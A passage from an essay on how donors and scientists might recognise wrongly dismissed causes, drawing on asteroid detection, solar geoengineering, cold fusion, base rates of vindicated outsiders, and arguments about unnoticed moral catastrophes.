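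Clark Chapman, an astronomer who took part in the workshop, says the subject suffered from a "giggle factor". Columnists made fun of Vice President Dan Quayle for raising it. The organisers of a 1988 conference at first rejected a paper by Chapman and David Morrison on the hazard, and the journal *Science* later turned down another without sending it to reviewers.

In 1992 a NASA committee proposed six telescopes that would cost $50 million to build and $10 million a year to run, and would find about three-quarters of the dangerous objects in 25 years. If impacts kill 300 people a year on average, the resulting catalogue stays useful for 50 years, and engineers can deflect any asteroid they know about, the telescopes would save about 11,250 lives on average for $300 million, or about $27,000 each. American agencies often value a life at $10 million, which is far more. But even Chapman thought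 that many other hazards, such as disease and war, deserved more urgent attention.

NASA had little interest in searching for asteroids. It reportedly set aside $1.5 million for the search but handed out less than $500,000 in 1993. Ridicule was part of the reason, but the official in charge of space science also thought the search competed with basic research. Edward Teller, a designer of the hydrogen bomb, wanted to practise deflecting asteroids with explosives, and many people suspected that weapons scientists were looking for a new use for the "Star Wars" missile defence programme.

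In July 1994 a comet hit Jupiter and left dark spots as large as the Earth. Congress asked for a survey plan before the last fragments had landed, but NASA advised against paying for it the following year because money was short. A false alarm and two Hollywood films revived interest in 1998, and NASA promised to roughly double its spending. By 2002 astronomers had found more than half of the large asteroids that come near the Earth, according to congressional testimony published by SpaceRef (2002), and so had more than halved the risk of an unforeseen catastrophe.

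None of these events changed the estimated risk much. Chapman says the estimates were sound by 1990 and similar to those made decades earlier. The cause gained status because people could picture the danger more easily.

### Solar geoengineering after Crutzen

Solar geoengineering means cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight, for example by spraying fine particles into the upper atmosphere. Scientists advising the American president suggested a version of it in 1965, but for decades few researchers studied it. Ben Kravitz, who entered the field in 2007, recalls in SRM360's *Different Takes* that it took him a couple of days to read every paper published on the subject.

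In 2006 Paul Crutzen, who had shared a Nobel Prize for his work on the ozone layer, published an essay arguing that geoengineering research should not be taboo. The number of papers on the subject then rose quickly. Crutzen's reputation seems to have mattered more than anything new in his argument. The climatologist Stephen Schneider said that "the messenger was the message", as UC San Diego's *Geoengineering Plans Must Account for Ecosystem Impacts* reports. But the political scientist Ina Möller points out that American and British institutions had begun holding workshops on the idea in 2003 and 2004, and she thinks these were probably at least as important as the essay.

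Funding for solar geoengineering grew later. SRM360's *Who Funds Work on Solar Geoengineering?* (2026) counts $19.1 million between 2011 and 2015 and $214 million between 2021 and 2025. Investors in a single company, Stardust Solutions, supplied $75 million of the later sum, but the rest is about seven times the earlier total. Climate change had also worsened by then, so greater respect for the subject can't explain all of the increase.

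The growth in funding doesn't show that the research was undervalued. Studies suggest that the technique could cool the planet by a degree or more, but its effects on regional rainfall and the ozone layer remain uncertain. There was also an argument for the old taboo. RealClimate (2006), a site run by climate scientists, said that the ideas deserved a fair hearing, but noted that people who opposed cutting emissions often seized on them whatever their merit. If the research weakens efforts to cut emissions, scientists may have been right to avoid it, even if the technique works. Mark Lawrence, who wrote one of the critical commentaries published with Crutzen's essay, still considers it an open question whether breaking the taboo was wise.

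### Cold fusion

In March 1989 the chemists Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons announced that they had produced nuclear fusion, the reaction that powers the sun, in a tabletop device at room temperature. Most laboratories that tried to repeat the result failed. That November a panel appointed by the US Department of Energy found no convincing evidence of a useful energy source. It advised against special funding but favoured modest support for a few careful experiments.

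In *Gatekeeping*, Messinger, Metzler and Price (2026) argue that scientists rejected cold fusion too quickly. Fleischmann and Pons had published so little detail that most of the failed attempts to replicate their experiment didn't truly repeat it. An editor at *Nature* wondered in print whether "unrestrained mockery" would have finished off the subject sooner. Messinger, Metzler and Price admit that their history is partial, and some of them work in the field.

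Mockery also made cold fusion harder to judge. David Goodstein, a physicist at the California Institute of Technology, wrote in 1994 that journals almost never published papers on it, and that researchers in the field seldom criticised each other for fear of helping their opponents. In these conditions, he wrote, "crackpots flourish". A stigmatised field can therefore come to deserve its bad reputation, even if it didn't at first.

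Several respectable funders have since taken another look at cold fusion. Google paid for about 12 projects involving some 30 researchers, who reported in 2019 that they had found no evidence of the effect. The work produced nine peer-reviewed papers, according to the University of Maryland's *Scientists Revisit the Cold Case of Cold Fusion*. The European Union gave nearly €10 million to two projects. ARPA-E, an American government agency, gave $10 million to eight more, which Nuclear News' *ARPA-E picks eight teams to prove—or debunk—low-energy nuclear reactions* (2023) describes as an attempt to break the stalemate.

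In 2025 a team led by one of Google's former grantees raised the rate of fusion in palladium by 15 per cent, using a method related to the one Fleischmann and Pons used in 1989. But fusion was already taking place because the team was also firing deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, at the metal. The science writer Philip Ball explains in *Has the case for fusion gone cold* that the result doesn't vindicate Fleischmann and Pons. The device produces about a billionth of a watt for every 15 watts it consumes, according to Nature Asia (2025). Messinger and colleagues still think it very likely that the critics dismissed some interesting science, but after 37 years nobody has produced a working energy source.

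The philosopher Huw Price has written about his own attempts to spot undervalued subjects. In *Risk and Scientific Reputation* (Price 2022), he describes a "reputation trap", in which people avoid a subject because anyone who takes it seriously loses respect. In 2012 he helped to plan a Cambridge research centre on threats to humanity, partly to make subjects that people thought "a bit flakey" more respectable. At least one of them, the risk from advanced AI, has since become much more respected.

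In 2015 Price applied similar reasoning to cold fusion, particularly to a reactor built by the engineer Andrea Rossi. He thought fraud and error were becoming less likely explanations for Rossi's results, and that the field would probably soon be mainstream. By the end of 2017, after a lawsuit and an unimpressive demonstration, he had lost confidence in Rossi.

Price could reply that the mistake did little harm. His main argument is that wrongly ignoring a source of clean energy would cost far more than wrongly investigating one. If such a source is worth $1 trillion, a $10 million test is worthwhile even if its chance of leading to one is only 1 in 100,000. But anyone can promise an enormous payoff, and by this reasoning the most extravagant promises would need the least evidence. A donor who can afford ten tests and has a thousand inventors asking for one still has to judge which are most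 likely to be right.

### The outsiders nobody remembers

Stories about vindicated outsiders make good causes look easier to spot than they are. Price mentions Barry Marshall and Robin Warren, who won a Nobel Prize for discovering that a bacterium causes stomach ulcers. Biographers rarely write about people who were just as confident in a worthless theory of ulcers. Suppose people remember 20 outsiders who were right and 20 who were wrong, but have forgotten another 1,960 who were wrong. Half of outsiders then seem to be right, when the true share is 1 per cent.

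A grant application that Price helped to write says that history contains far more failed fringe proposals than vindicated ones, but it gives no figures. Nobody seems to have counted them systematically. A researcher could take every proposal that a funder rejected as too strange in, say, 1990 and find out what became of each. Even this would miss good ideas that went untested because they were rejected.

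Reviewing dismissed causes at random would avoid that problem. But if 1 in 100 is excellent, a useful estimate would need hundreds of reviews, because a sample of 50 has about a 60 per cent chance of containing none.

It would be easier to start with lists of neglected causes that were published in advance. In March 2024, 80,000 Hours' *Particularly neglected causes you could work on* named six, including the governance of outer space, the suffering of wild animals and the possible sentience of AI systems, and warned that they "might be full of dead ends". Someone could check in 2040 how all six turned out, looking at results as well as budgets, because a cause can attract money without deserving it.

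### Signs of an undervalued cause

People looking for undervalued causes sometimes rely on signs, such as critics who mock a cause without giving arguments. A sign helps only if it is more common among good causes than bad ones. Suppose 1 per cent of dismissed causes are excellent, and critics mock 60 per cent of the excellent ones this way and 40 per cent of the rest. A dismissed cause that is mocked this way then has about a 1.5 per cent chance of being excellent. With three independent signs of the same strength, the chance would be about 3.3 per cent.

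Mockery alone is weak evidence, since people mocked both asteroid detection and cold fusion. Whether critics can answer the main argument is a more useful test. By 1990 few opponents of asteroid surveys had a rival estimate of how often large asteroids hit the Earth. Critics of cold fusion, by contrast, had specific objections to the measurements. They also asked why nobody had detected the gamma rays that fusion should produce. *Cold fusion back in the spotlight (courtesy of Templeton)* (Why Evolution Is True, 2015) repeated that objection a quarter of a century later. But experts don't have time to rebut every odd idea, so a lack of counterarguments may only mean that nobody bothered. A donor can find out by paying a qualified sceptic to write the best case against the cause.

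Private concern that exceeds public concern is a better sign in principle, because it suggests that people are keeping quiet to protect their reputations, as some AI researchers did before 2023. But supporters of almost any cause can claim that experts secretly agree with them, so the sign is weak without an anonymous survey. Private opinion can also be wrong. When the Department of Energy asked 18 reviewers about cold fusion in 2004, a third were at least somewhat convinced that there was evidence of nuclear reactions. That is far more support than the field's public reputation suggests, yet two decades later there is still no reliable experiment.

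People who convert to a cause can mislead too. Rob Duncan, an expert in measuring energy, assumed that cold fusion had failed until the television programme *60 Minutes* sent him to a laboratory in Israel in 2009. After two days there he decided that the unexplained heat was real, and he later worked on the subject. By Trammell's reasoning, Duncan's change of mind is better evidence than the support of a lifelong enthusiast. But Google's researchers also started with an open mind, and they found no evidence of cold fusion. A donor needs to know what everyone who examined a cause concluded, including those who lost interest and said no more about it.

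Another proposed sign of an undervalued cause is that its beneficiaries have no voice. This is a good reason to expect neglect, but it doesn't show that there is anyone to help. *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe* (Williams 2015) raises the possibility that every human brain contains a second, subordinate mind that can never speak for itself. If so, the United States has about 300 million such minds. They would have even less of a voice than farmed fish, but it is far from clear that they exist. The sign would also have missed asteroid detection, whose beneficiaries include every living voter.

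Asteroid detection had more ordinary advantages. Outsiders could check the numbers, astronomers knew what to do next, and the work was cheap. Cold fusion was cheap to study too, but nobody could describe an experiment that worked every time. All three advantages are sensible things to look for in any grant, but they favour causes that are easy to measure. AI safety in 2010 would have done badly on these criteria, because nobody could estimate the risk reliably or say which research would reduce it.

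### Treating unpopularity as a merit

Dismissal alone is not a good reason to support a cause. In the example of 1,000 causes, a donor who chose dismissed causes at random would be wrong 99 times out of 100. Some people still see dismissal as a sign of value, and comparisons with persecuted geniuses make this mistake tempting. In 2015 Tom Darden, Rossi's main American backer, told cold fusion researchers in Padua that society had attacked them for three decades, and reminded them that they were meeting in Galileo's home.

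Price wrote that readers who had not studied the evidence but thought less of him for taking cold fusion seriously were showing a symptom of the reputation trap. That may be true of some of them, but a supporter of any cause can say the same and then treat every doubter as further proof.

Deciding in advance which results would count as failure gives some protection against backing a bad idea for too long. Darden's company was willing to gamble on an unpopular idea, but when Rossi claimed a fee of $89 million after a year-long test of the reactor, the company wasn't convinced by the results and refused to pay.

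### Moral mistakes that nobody has noticed

A test can show whether a reactor produces energy, but no experiment can settle whether a shrimp's suffering matters as much as a person's. Williams nevertheless argues that present-day society is probably committing some moral catastrophe without knowing it, because nearly every earlier society did. The Romans, for example, thought themselves civilised because they had abolished human sacrifice, but they still crucified people and kept slaves.

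His second argument is about probability. Suppose that, on each of 15 independent questions, people are 95 per cent sure their society isn't making a catastrophic mistake. The questions might include how it treats animals, prisoners and the distant poor. The chance that it is avoiding such a mistake on all 15 is 0.95^15, or about 46 per cent, so it is more likely than not to be making at least one.

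The result depends on how confident people should be and on whether the possible mistakes are independent. Raising confidence on each question from 95 to 99 per cent lowers the chance of at least one catastrophe from 54 to 14 per cent. If confidence stays at 95 per cent but the mistakes always occur together, the chance is 5 per cent. Williams thinks that 54 per cent is too low, because the full list is longer and some of the mistakes rule each other out, such as punishing criminals too harshly and too leniently. If no two of the 15 mistakes could occur together, the chance would be 75 per cent.

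Even so, each of the 15 has only a 5 per cent chance of being a catastrophe. The argument gives people a reason to think that important causes are going unrecognised, but it doesn't help them find one. An overlooked catastrophe also doesn't have to be a low-status cause. Abortion, prisons and global poverty are all on Williams's list, and each has campaigners whose own side admires them.

Williams doubts that people can protect themselves by guarding against each possible mistake separately. A country might be fighting too many foreign wars or too few, and money spent on one danger isn't available for another. He recommends faster intellectual progress, and a society rich and flexible enough to change course once it discovers its mistakes. Laws that expire unless legislators renew them would help. In 1861, by contrast, the US Congress passed a constitutional amendment that would have permanently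 prevented the federal government from abolishing slavery, though the states never ratified it.

A donor following this advice might fund many small investigations and hold back most of the money until some of them succeed. Williams goes much further, suggesting that people might accept a lower standard of living and less privacy to speed up the search, though he concedes that these sacrifices could themselves be moral mistakes.
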